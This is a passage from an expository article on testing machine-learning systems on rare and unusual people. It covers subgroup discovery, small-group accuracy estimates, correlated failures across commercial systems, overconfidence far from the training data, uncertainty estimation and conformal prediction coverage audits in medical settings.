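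A discovered group is also hard to act on if nobody can say what its members have in common. The skin groups matched visible features such as a lesion's size and colour, but the chest X-ray groups didn't match any recorded attribute well. *Beyond Metadata* presents CAPRA, a method that instead estimates familiar attributes, such as age bracket and image quality, from the image itself. Researchers adjust these estimates using a small set of images with true labels. On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to errors in 83% of cases, compared with 38% for groups based on image similarity alone. On chest X-rays, a competing method agreed more often than CAPRA (84% against 71%).

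CAPRA's groups have names a doctor can understand, but estimated attributes are probably least reliable for outliers. Age estimates skew toward the average, so a method that guesses age from an image will tend to put some of the oldest patients in a younger bracket. The model's errors on those patients would then be counted in the younger group's results.

### Sorting people by how unusual they are

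Another option is to skip named groups and compare the most unusual cases with the rest, much as Treviranus's argument about disabled people would suggest. *Centering the Margins* (2023) did this with software that scores online comments for abuse, using 20,589 comments labelled with the demographic groups they mentioned. It picked out the most isolated 5% using local outlier factor, a method that compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Comments with unusual combinations of groups mentioned an average of 3.7 identities, compared with 1.5 for the others.

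Perspective, a widely used scoring tool, had a mean squared error on these comments that was 70.4% higher for attacks on identity and 35.6% higher for toxicity in general. A second model's error was 14.0% higher, while a third model's was 2.1% lower. When the researchers instead selected comments with unusual wording, the third model's error was 35.2% higher. An evaluator who used only one definition of "unusual" could have missed the third model's higher error.

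Part of the gap may exist because the demographic outliers contained more abuse, not because they were unusual. Their identity-attack scores were 86% higher than those of other comments, and even a model that gave every comment the same low score would have larger errors on a group with more abuse. Because the outliers were comments about people, the study also can't show how well the tools handle comments written by unusual people.

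*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, shows a more basic limit of sorting by distance. For each task, the researchers trained hundreds to thousands of models on data from some sources and tested them on data from another. Models that do better on the original data usually do better on the new data too. For 1,800 chest X-ray models, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. An algorithm then searched the new data for the images that would make this correlation as low as possible. It selected 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, and on those the correlation was −0.60, so models that were better on the original data tended to be worse on these images.

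The affected part ranged from about 6% of the new data for drawings of objects to about 75% for chest X-rays. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but the percentages only give the largest part of the data on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, the original accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the best model on average may be far from the worst on that part.

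Salaudeen and colleagues compared their selection with the images farthest from the training data, and those images didn't show the reversal. This is probably because the failures come from misleading clues, which an image can contain or lack without looking unusual. An X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain may resemble thousands of other X-rays. Testing the most unusual people is worthwhile, but it would miss people whose images resemble the training data and lack the clue the software relies on.

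The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images weren't simply the hardest ones. On the chest X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest. A hospital that chooses a model by average accuracy may therefore pick one of the worse ones for these patients.

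### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Once evaluators have identified a group, they may still have data on too few of its members to measure a model's performance well. Statisticians often deal with this by using data from similar groups. For example, results for older women and for Hispanic patients can help estimate how well a model works for older Hispanic women.

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) built a second statistical model to describe how the tested system's scores vary with age, sex, race and the true outcome. They used this model to simulate many scores for each group, then calculated accuracy measures from the simulated scores. To check the method, they took 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, treated the results on the full data as the truth, and tried to recover them from samples of 5,000 patients. The method improved the estimates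 most for the smallest groups. However, its uncertainty intervals were slightly too narrow, and in simulations an oversimplified second model sometimes gave worse estimates than using each group's data alone.

Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure directly, so their method also works for measures such as a speech recogniser's word error rate. They include a term for every combination of attributes, with a penalty that keeps each term small unless the data support a larger one. In their tests, their method was more accurate than Miller and colleagues' method.

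Both methods reduce random error at the price of some bias. In the simplest version, groups' true accuracies follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a group's observed accuracy $Z$ has a sampling error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

$$\hat\mu = wZ + (1-w)m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose accuracy averages 90% across groups, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the group of interest has 20 members. Then $\sigma$ is about 6.7 points, so $w$ is one sixth. If the system is right about 12 of the 20, the observed accuracy is 60%, but the estimate is 85%. With 100 members and the same observed accuracy, the estimate would still be 75%.

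For most groups this is an improvement, because it reduces the typical error from 6.7 points to 2.7. But if the system really is right only 60% of the time for this group, the estimate will be about 25 points too high on average. This is regression toward the mean again, with accuracy in place of age, and it can hide the failure the evaluator was looking for. The formula treats a group at 60% as practically impossible, since it would be 10 standard deviations below the mean. A real group of outliers may differ from other groups in ways the bell curve doesn't allow for.

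The raw count can show that a group may be doing much worse than the estimate suggests. If the group's true accuracy were 90%, the chance of getting 12 or fewer answers right out of 20 would be about 1 in 2,400. Evaluators should therefore publish "12 of 20" beside the estimate of 85%, and investigate any group where the two are far apart. They can also replace the bell curve with a distribution that allows for a few extreme groups. Miller and colleagues recommend going back to the group's own data if the second model fits it poorly, though 20 people may be too few to tell whether it does.

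Borrowing also requires a suitable group to borrow from. The studies tested combinations of common attributes, so each group shared its individual attributes with larger groups. For someone with a one-in-100,000 condition, there may be no comparable group. Miller and colleagues also warn that the method can make gaps between groups harder to measure, because it makes the groups' estimates depend on one another.

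### Synthetic test cases

Evaluators can also create the missing cases, for example by slowing the pulse in a real ECG or simulating a street with a wheelchair user who travels backwards. Because they control what changes, they know the right answer and can test one feature at a time, as Bissoto and colleagues did with their artificial marks.

A synthetic case is most convincing when it exposes a failure that evaluators can confirm in reality. If a vehicle hits a simulated wheelchair user, the developer has a good reason to test the situation on a track. A success is weaker evidence, since the simulation may leave out whatever makes the real case difficult, and adding more cases doesn't solve this. If a program generates 10,000 voices from recordings of five people with a rare speech disorder, the confidence interval around the measured accuracy will be very narrow, but it will apply to the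 generated voices and not to a sixth person with the disorder. Synthetic testing also misses any unusual case that evaluators don't think to create.

### Choosing a summary measure

With dozens of groups, evaluators usually want a single number. Worst-group accuracy is easy to understand, and an improvement for the majority can't offset a failure elsewhere. But like the rare-case performance gap, it depends on who made the list of groups. It also needs a minimum group size, because otherwise one error in a group of one would give a score of zero. In one of its comparisons, *Beyond Metadata* leaves out groups with fewer than 20 members, so a system could fail everyone in a group of 19 without changing the result.

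A second measure needs no list. Evaluators sort the cases by loss and average the worst fraction, such as the worst 5%. This works well for errors that vary in size, like the number of years by which an age estimate is off. It is useless for answers that are simply right or wrong. If a fraction $e$ of all answers are wrong, the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right),$$

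which depends only on the overall error rate. With 5% of answers wrong, the worst 10% of cases always have an error rate of 50%, whether the errors are scattered at random or all fall on people with Down syndrome. To tell these apart, evaluators first have to estimate each person's chance of an error from their traits, and such estimates are least certain for outliers. Wrong labels are another problem, since a correct answer with a wrong label looks like a large error and goes straight into the worst fraction.

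Multicalibration concerns confidence instead of accuracy. Ordinary calibration can hide overconfidence about outliers, as in the earlier example of 980 ordinary cases and 20 unusual ones. Multicalibration requires a model's stated probabilities to be about right within every one of many overlapping groups. If $f(X)$ is the model's stated probability of an outcome $Y$, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if not, then roughly

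$$\big|\,E[\,Y - v \mid X \in g,\; f(X) = v\,]\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

for every group $g$ and every probability $v$ that the model gives, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. (The coverage of prediction ranges can differ between subgroups in a similar way.)

The overlap is useful for people with several unusual traits. If each group is defined by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each of 10 yes-or-no attributes, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, groups, and every person belongs to 1,024 of them. But a group of 30 people spread over 10 levels of confidence has an average of only three people at each level, which is too few to verify the requirement. Evaluators therefore have to exclude the smallest groups or tolerate larger errors in them. A model can also be well calibrated for a group without being useful to its members. If 20% of the group have a disease and the model gives every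 member a probability of 20%, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish members who are ill from those who aren't.

For a group with 30 members, a plain count of successes and failures is probably more informative than any of these summaries. Worst-group accuracy is a reasonable choice for comparing systems on a fixed list of larger groups, and multicalibration makes most sense where people act directly on the predicted probabilities.

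### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose an evaluator divides 3,000 people into 100 groups of 30, and the system's true accuracy is 90% in every group. By chance alone, the worst group will have seven or eight failures on average, which gives an observed accuracy of about 74%. An evaluator who reports only that group's result will wrongly suggest that the system works much worse for its members.

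A fresh sample corrects this. If the system's true accuracy for the supposedly worst group is 90%, it will be correct for an average of 27 out of 30 new people from that group, because the bad luck that singled out the group doesn't carry over. If the true accuracy is 60%, the new result will be close to 60%. The evaluator has to fix the definition of the group before looking at the new results, since changing it afterwards would restart the search for the worst group.

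Very small groups may not have another 30 members to test. The evaluator can split the available people in half, using one half to search and the other to measure, but the interval for 15 people is very wide. Or the evaluator can keep everyone together and demand stronger evidence. If every group's true accuracy is 90%, the chance that at least one of 100 groups of 30 has 10 or more failures is a little under 5%, so a group with 10 failures deserves attention, while one with seven doesn't stand out. This stricter standard will miss some real problems. The evaluator could judge a group by the ordinary standard if someone had suspected it before the test, for example for a medical reason.

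As a related precaution, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that their algorithm hadn't used to select the images. The result shows that the reversal isn't a quirk of particular models. But they didn't test the selection on new patients, and a hospital can't tell from a list of images which of its own patients belong to the affected part.

### People whom every system fails

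If one voice assistant can't understand a person, they can buy another, but this doesn't help if the others fail too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often different systems fail on the same case. It used existing results from commercial systems by companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each of 11 datasets. The share of cases that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1% across the datasets. For five of the datasets, the table shows this share and the share expected if the systems' errors were independent, which is the product of the three error rates.

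| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
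| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

In the first four rows, more than half of the best system's errors were cases that the other two also got wrong. Switching systems would therefore have helped less than half the time. (The study counted recordings, images and reviews. Someone whose command fails once may succeed on the next try, so these are not shares of people.)

When a system improved from one year to the next, it was less likely to fix errors that both other systems also made. These made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong didn't change. Amazon's system corrected 78 of these reviews but made new errors on 78 others that the other two systems also got wrong.

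Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. A second opinion from a model might therefore catch some errors that a second dermatologist would repeat, although two of each is a very small sample. The models' overlap varied with skin colour. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin colour.

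Systems can fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, even if the systems share no flaw. For example, if two systems never fail on 80% of cases and fail half the time, independently, on the other 20%, each has an error rate of 10%. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will fail on 1% of cases, but both actually fail on 5%. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty was part of the explanation. Systems failed together more often on faces whose expression human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces where all or most labellers agreed. Difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

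*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the consequences by simulating a job market in which employers use the same or different models to screen résumés. If the models share errors, an applicant with an unusual career could be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

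Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed test results from 72 language models on 14,042 questions and from 451 models on 11,994 others. Once they allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult, and the calculation will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity appeared only when the analysis included models from other companies, which did well on questions that OpenAI's had failed, or the reverse. They conclude that the data can't settle whether the models agree because they share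 blind spots or because some questions are harder.

When testing models on unusual people, evaluators need to consider who finds a case hard. If a man's family easily understands his speech but no voice assistant does, the difficulty lies at least partly in the assistants. Comparing the assistants only with each other can't reveal this, so evaluators would also need to compare them with human listeners who know him or with a recogniser trained on his voice.

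A company can't tell from its own results whether other companies' systems fail the same people. Kathleen Creel, who helped study the commercial systems, says in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that providers may not know when this happens, and that she doesn't expect improvement unless policy encourages monitoring across systems. Such monitoring requires testing every system on the same people. If three assistants each fail 20% of a group, anywhere from zero to 20% of the group could be left without a working assistant, and separate tests with different volunteers can't narrow that range.

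## Estimating uncertainty for an outlier

A doctor who knows a system's error rate for a group still doesn't know how far to trust its prediction for one patient in that group. The system also has to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, which is hardest to do well for people unlike those in its training data.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Suppose a model gives two patients a 50% chance of responding to a drug. Carla resembles 10,000 earlier patients, half of whom responded. David resembles only two, one of whom responded. The 95% interval for the true response rate is 49% to 51% for people like Carla and about 9% to 91% for people like David.

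Carla's uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, so data from more patients like her would leave the figure near 50%. David's is largely epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant data, and data from more patients like him could change the figure substantially. The model gives both patients 50%, although a doctor might offer Carla the drug as having an even chance of working and look for more information about David.

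Whether uncertainty counts as noise depends on what developers measure. If a gene test separated responders from non-responders, Carla's 50% chance of responding would move close to 0% or 100%. The uncertainty about her response is noise only for a model that lacks the test result.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A model should become less confident the more a person differs from the people in its training data, but a common kind of neural network becomes more confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged.

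Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores follow a straight-line formula. Someone who starts at zero and moves outwards in a fixed direction $x$ eventually enters a last region and never leaves it. From there on, the score of class $k$ at distance $\alpha$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed numbers. The network turns scores into probabilities by comparing their exponentials. If $k$ is the class whose score rises fastest, its probability is

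$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,+\, (a_j - a_k)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the network approaches 100% confidence.

Suppose a network has learned to detect heart disease from people whose main heart chamber measures 40 to 60 mm across. Its scores for "diseased" and "healthy" are equal at 55 mm, and each additional millimetre raises the "diseased" score by half a point relative to the "healthy" score. Its confidence in disease is 73% at 57 mm, 92% at 60 mm and 99.3% for a rower with a chamber of 65 mm, although no training example was that large. The network could be right about the rower if the pattern continues beyond 60 mm, but it would be just as confident if the pattern stopped there.

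Recalibration doesn't solve this. A standard method divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing by two would lower the rower's figure to 92%, but the network would reach 99.3% again at 75 mm.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. When they forced the results back into the valid pixel range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images.

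They then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise. The digit network's average confidence fell from 65% to 24% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters. An unusual person's record is more like the letters than the clothing, because it resembles ordinary records in most respects.

### Three ways to account for distance

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that starts from an assumption about how quickly similarity fades with distance. Take a single earlier patient whose outcome is known exactly, and a new patient at distance $d$. In a common version, the uncertainty about the new patient is

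$$\sigma(d) = s\sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}},$$

where $s$ is the uncertainty before seeing any data and $\ell$ is the assumed scale of similarity. If the earlier patient's pulse was 60 and $\ell$ is 10 beats, the uncertainty is 47% of its starting level at a pulse of 55, 80% at 50 and 99% at 40. The model therefore becomes less certain about an outlier, as it should. But with $\ell$ set to 40 beats, the figure at a pulse of 40 would be 47% instead of 99%. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, note critics' warning about Bayesian ranges, the family to which these belong: they can easily contain the truth more or less often than stated unless the model's assumptions are correct. Few examples exist near an outlier to check them. The prediction itself also drifts back to the starting assumption, usually the average.

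An ensemble is a set of models, typically trained from different random starting values. Developers treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If every model gives a patient 50%, the models agree that the outcome is noisy. If half of them give 2% and half give 98%, the average is again 50%, but they have learned conflicting rules. One common measure, in which $H$ is entropy (0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two), is

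$$H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{each prediction}),$$

which is 0 bits when they all give 50% and 0.86 bits when they split.

This works only if the models disagree where data are missing, and they may not. Suppose the networks in an ensemble add between 0.4 and 0.6 points per millimetre in the heart example. Their confidence in disease then ranges from 69% to 77% for someone at 57 mm, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% for the rower at 65 mm. The networks therefore agree more closely about the rower, who is outside the data, than about someone within it.

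An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data, often without using the model's answer. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them; a large error suggests that the record is unlike the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person is from the average while accounting for correlations between traits. The person in the earlier example who was high on one of two closely correlated traits and low on the other is 2.1 units from the average by ordinary distance, but 6.7 by Mahalanobis distance. Using any such detector means assuming that the measurements it uses are the ones that matter.

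### Tests on intensive-care patients and skin conditions

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested many of these methods on models that predict death in intensive care, using two American datasets with 21,139 and 38,072 stays. They also tried Gaussian processes, which couldn't handle that much data. In one experiment they multiplied a randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more certain as the value became more extreme, as the theory predicts. The exceptions were the autoencoder and a simpler detector of the same kind, along with two of the neural methods, one of which was poor at predicting deaths.

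In a more realistic experiment, Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of training and checked whether the models' uncertainty was higher for them. The groups included newborns, Black patients, emergency admissions and people with epilepsy or thyroid disorders. Uncertainty was clearly higher only for the newborns. The other groups differed from the training patients on many measurements but were still scattered among them, so distance barely distinguished them.

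Failing to flag an unfamiliar group does harm only if the model also predicts poorly for that group. For emergency admissions, which were left out of training, the models' AUROC for predicting death was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models overall, and their uncertainty estimates gave almost no warning. Leaving these patients out of training may not explain the whole drop, because they may be harder to rank by risk.

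Diseases too rare for a model to learn individually pose a similar problem. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 skin cases from California and Hawaii. They trained a model to identify the 26 most common conditions and tested whether it could detect when a patient had one of 199 rarer ones. Each rare condition had fewer than 100 cases, but together they made up about a fifth of the total.

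Low confidence alone separated rare conditions from common ones with an AUROC of 0.721, and Mahalanobis distance did worse, at 0.681. The best single method, at 0.794, was to train the model on 68 of the rare conditions, each with its own label, and then add up the probabilities of all 68 labels. A high total suggested that a patient had some rare condition, even one missing from the training data, as all 65 rare conditions in the test were. The method also raised accuracy on the common conditions from 69% to 74%. However, its results depended on how heavily the developers weighted the broad distinction between rare and common. When they gave it ten times the weight, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%.

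Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare condition, and accepts 160 false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the experiments' figures imply that plain confidence would flag about 99 of the 200, and the best method about 125. Both experiments are old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may do better.

### Unusual but healthy, ordinary but different

Even a perfect detector of unusual people would not reliably detect wrong answers, because the model's pattern still holds for some outliers and its predictions for them are correct. The detector would rightly flag the rower with the 65 mm chamber, but the flag means only that the model has seen few hearts like this one. A doctor who understands that will look for better evidence, such as an earlier scan, but software that treats the flag as an abnormal result will send a healthy person for tests.

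Uncertainty estimates can also miss an outlier whose recorded measurements are ordinary. Suppose a model recommends drug doses from age, weight and kidney function, and 1% of people have an unrecorded gene variant that makes them clear the drug slowly. They need 2 mg, while everyone else with the same measurements needs 10 mg. A carrier of average age and weight has thousands of close neighbours in the data, so a Gaussian process gives a narrow range. The models in an ensemble agree because they all learned from the other 99%. An out-of-distribution detector doesn't flag the carrier. All three methods fail because the carrier is unusual only in a trait that nobody measured. Recording the variant, or how the person reacted to an earlier dose, would reveal the difference.

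### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about distance by using a model's actual errors on held-out cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the usual version:

1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train any model on the training part.
3. Use it to predict each of the $n$ calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
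4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a target of $1-\alpha$, pick the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new person, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the fourth step picks the 90th smallest error. If that error is 18 years for a model that estimates age from an ECG, a predicted age of 70 becomes a range of 52 to 88. When the model chooses between diagnoses instead of predicting a number, the same procedure produces a set of possible diagnoses.

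The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. If the new person comes from the same population as the calibration cases, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the range contains the true value. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although the ranges will be wide. It doesn't apply to someone from a different population, such as an elite rower whose range is based on errors for hospital patients.

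### What 90% coverage allows

Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, is an average over everybody. If 99% of people have coverage of 90.9% and the other 1% have none, the average is $0.99 \times 90.9\% = 90\%$, and the guarantee holds. The 1% could be the carriers in the dosing example. A method with 90% coverage could even fail every member of a group as large as 10% of the population, if it never failed anyone else. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

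Coverage can also be uneven for less dramatic reasons. In the earlier ECG example, the predictions for 95-year-olds average only 82. If everything follows bell curves, a range of 18 years either side of the prediction has 90% coverage overall, but it contains the true age of about 95% of 51-year-olds, who are at the average age, and only 70% of 95-year-olds. Coverage varies this way with age even though it is exactly 90% among people who share any given ECG.

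### Why no method can promise coverage to each person

An outlier would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly their own measurements, but no useful method can give one without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that any method that gives such a guarantee for every population must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost everyone whose exact measurements nobody else shares. When traits are measured finely, that is nearly everybody. The calibration data then contain no exact match for the new person, so nobody can rule out a jump in outcomes at that exact point, and only an infinite range is safe. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats this as a fundamental limit.

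Researchers can avoid the result by assuming that similar people have similar outcomes and averaging over a person's neighbours. The assumption is reasonable for many traits, but an outlier has few neighbours.

A weaker guarantee covers every group above a certain size. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of its patients, without specifying the groups. It can achieve this by aiming for 99.9% coverage overall. At most 0.1% of all patients then fall outside their ranges, so even if they all belong to one group that makes up 1% of patients, at least 90% of that group is still covered. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude approach. If errors follow a bell curve, the 99.9% ranges are twice as wide as 90% ranges. The hospital also needs at least 999 calibration cases to produce finite ranges.

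### Calibrating each group separately

If the hospital can define its groups, it can run the calibration steps separately for each one, so that the range for a person over 80 comes from the errors on other people over 80. This guarantees coverage within each group, but small groups supply few cases. With nine calibration cases, a tenth person has a one in ten chance of having the largest error, so using the largest of the nine errors gives exactly 90% coverage. With eight cases, the largest error gives 88.9%, and since there is no larger error to use, the method has to report an infinite range to meet a 90% target. A 95% target requires at least 19 cases.

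Nine is a bare minimum. The 90% is an average over all the sets of nine people the hospital might have recruited. In about 13% of such sets ($0.8^9$), the range would contain the true value for fewer than 80% of the group.

### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) audited coverage in two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, with 400 and 658 participants. Two forecasting models used data from a single visit to predict brain scans, cognitive scores and other markers up to four years ahead. A later visit counted as covered only if every audited marker fell within its predicted range. The table shows one model's coverage in the smaller study, against a target of 90%.

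| Group | Visits | Same calibration for everyone | Separate calibration | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Two copies of the high-risk APOE4 gene variant | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| More severe dementia (score above 4) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Non-white | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |

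Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. Calibrating everyone together makes the ranges too narrow for groups with unusually large errors, however much data is added. Calibrating each group separately fixes this but leaves too few cases in each group. When a group is below the minimum size, the calculated range is infinite, which the researchers regarded as useless to a doctor. They used the largest error seen instead, which gives average coverage of $n/(n+1)$ for a group of $n$ cases, or 75% for three cases. Separate calibration made results considerably worse for non-white participants, whom the shared calibration had served well.

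The repair first calibrates each group separately. It then pools calibration errors across ten rounds of training, always using a model that hadn't trained on the person in question, which raises the typical number of visits per group and forecast period from about 17 to 78. Finally, it never lets a group's range become narrower than the shared one. In both studies, the repair raised coverage for people aged 80 or over from about 85% to 92–93%. However, it can make ranges much wider. For people with more severe dementia in the smaller study, they were about twice as wide as the shared ones. Pooling also weakens the formal guarantee to slightly under 80% overall for a 90% target, although actual coverage was much higher.

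The results for single groups are less certain than they look. For more severe dementia, the improvement from 82.5% to 90% is a change from 33 to 36 of 40 visits. The overall pattern is better evidence, since the shared calibration fell short by an average of 6.1 points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9) across groups defined by genetic risk or severity but was on target on average for demographic groups. According to the audit's abstract, the shared calibration failed high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons. The failure rates in the main text are 44% for shared calibration and 71% for separate, so the 57 probably counts comparisons in which either failed.

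The repair didn't fully work for people with two risk factors. Among carriers of the gene variant who also had more severe dementia, shared calibration had 64% coverage at a 90% target. After all the repairs, coverage was still about 91% at a 95% target. The typical calibration group had 12 visits.

### Groups that overlap

Ordinary separate calibration puts each person in one group, but a woman of 85 with dementia belongs to several. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by letting the allowed error vary from person to person. It is a sum of adjustable amounts, one for each group the person belongs to, and the method fits all the amounts together from the calibration errors. A randomised version has exactly the target coverage in every listed group. Without the randomisation, coverage in group $G$ satisfies

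$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage in } G \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)},$$

where $P(G)$ is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group of 5% lies between 90% and 94%. For a group of 0.1%, which supplies about ten cases, the upper limit is above 100%. Members of that group are still safe from ranges that miss too often, but their ranges may be too wide to be useful.

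Gibbs and colleagues also extend the method from fixed groups to smoothly defined neighbourhoods, such as people near a certain age. Exact coverage is impossible for these neighbourhoods, but the method estimates how far coverage in each one departs from the target. For an outlier, an estimated coverage of 75% is more useful than a nominal 90% that may not apply to them.

In the Alzheimer's audit, the coverage of this method and the three-part repair differed by an average of only one point. This method gave wider ranges for the high-risk clinical groups, by about 18% for one forecasting model at a 95% target and by more for the other.

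### Rare diagnoses and unlisted groups

Rare diagnoses need a different kind of group, because nobody knows a patient's diagnosis in advance. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, studied the same problem in photographs of objects. Ordinary conformal prediction left out the correct label too often when it was rare, and less often than the target error rate allowed when it was common. Their method makes it harder for common labels that the model ranks low to enter a set, which leaves more room for rare ones. On one large collection, this cut the coverage gap between common and rare labels from 2.2 to 1.1 points and the average set from 36 labels to 34. A refined version reduced the average error in coverage for individual labels only from 19.0 to 15.9 points. The study included no patients, and a list of 34 diagnoses would be of little use to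 a doctor.

Other methods try to avoid needing a list of groups. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (October 2026), Zhong, Tai and colleagues train a model to recognise cases with similar patterns of error and let them share calibration data. On American hospital records, coverage for groups defined by race, gender and insurance differed from 90% by an average of 27.1 percentage points with ordinary conformal prediction, 0.8 with the new method and 0.5 with a rival. The 27.1 may exaggerate the usual problem, since even the ordinary method's overall coverage varied a great deal between runs. These groups are also far larger than most groups of outliers.

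A hospital can check its own ranges without listing groups either. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict which people's true values will fall outside their ranges. If coverage were 90% for everyone, no model could do better on new people than giving each of them a 10% chance of a miss, so a model that reliably does better shows that coverage is uneven. Comparing groups one by one needs much more data. With groups of 30, measured coverage would differ from 90% by about 4 points on average, even if true coverage were 90% in every group.

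A single summary number can still hide outliers. If 1% of people have no coverage and the rest have 90.9%, the average departure from 90% is only 1.8 points. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also predicts coverage for each person, separates shortfalls from excesses. One of its measures is the average shortfall among people whose estimated coverage is too low, which would be 90 points in this example.

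The second model also has to learn from examples. In a sample of 1,000 patients, a group that makes up 1% has ten people, which may be too few for the model to find a pattern, so finding none doesn't show that coverage is even. If those ten are the carriers in the dosing example, even 100,000 patients wouldn't be enough, because nothing in the records distinguishes a carrier from anyone else.

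## Whether systems recognise the limits of their competence

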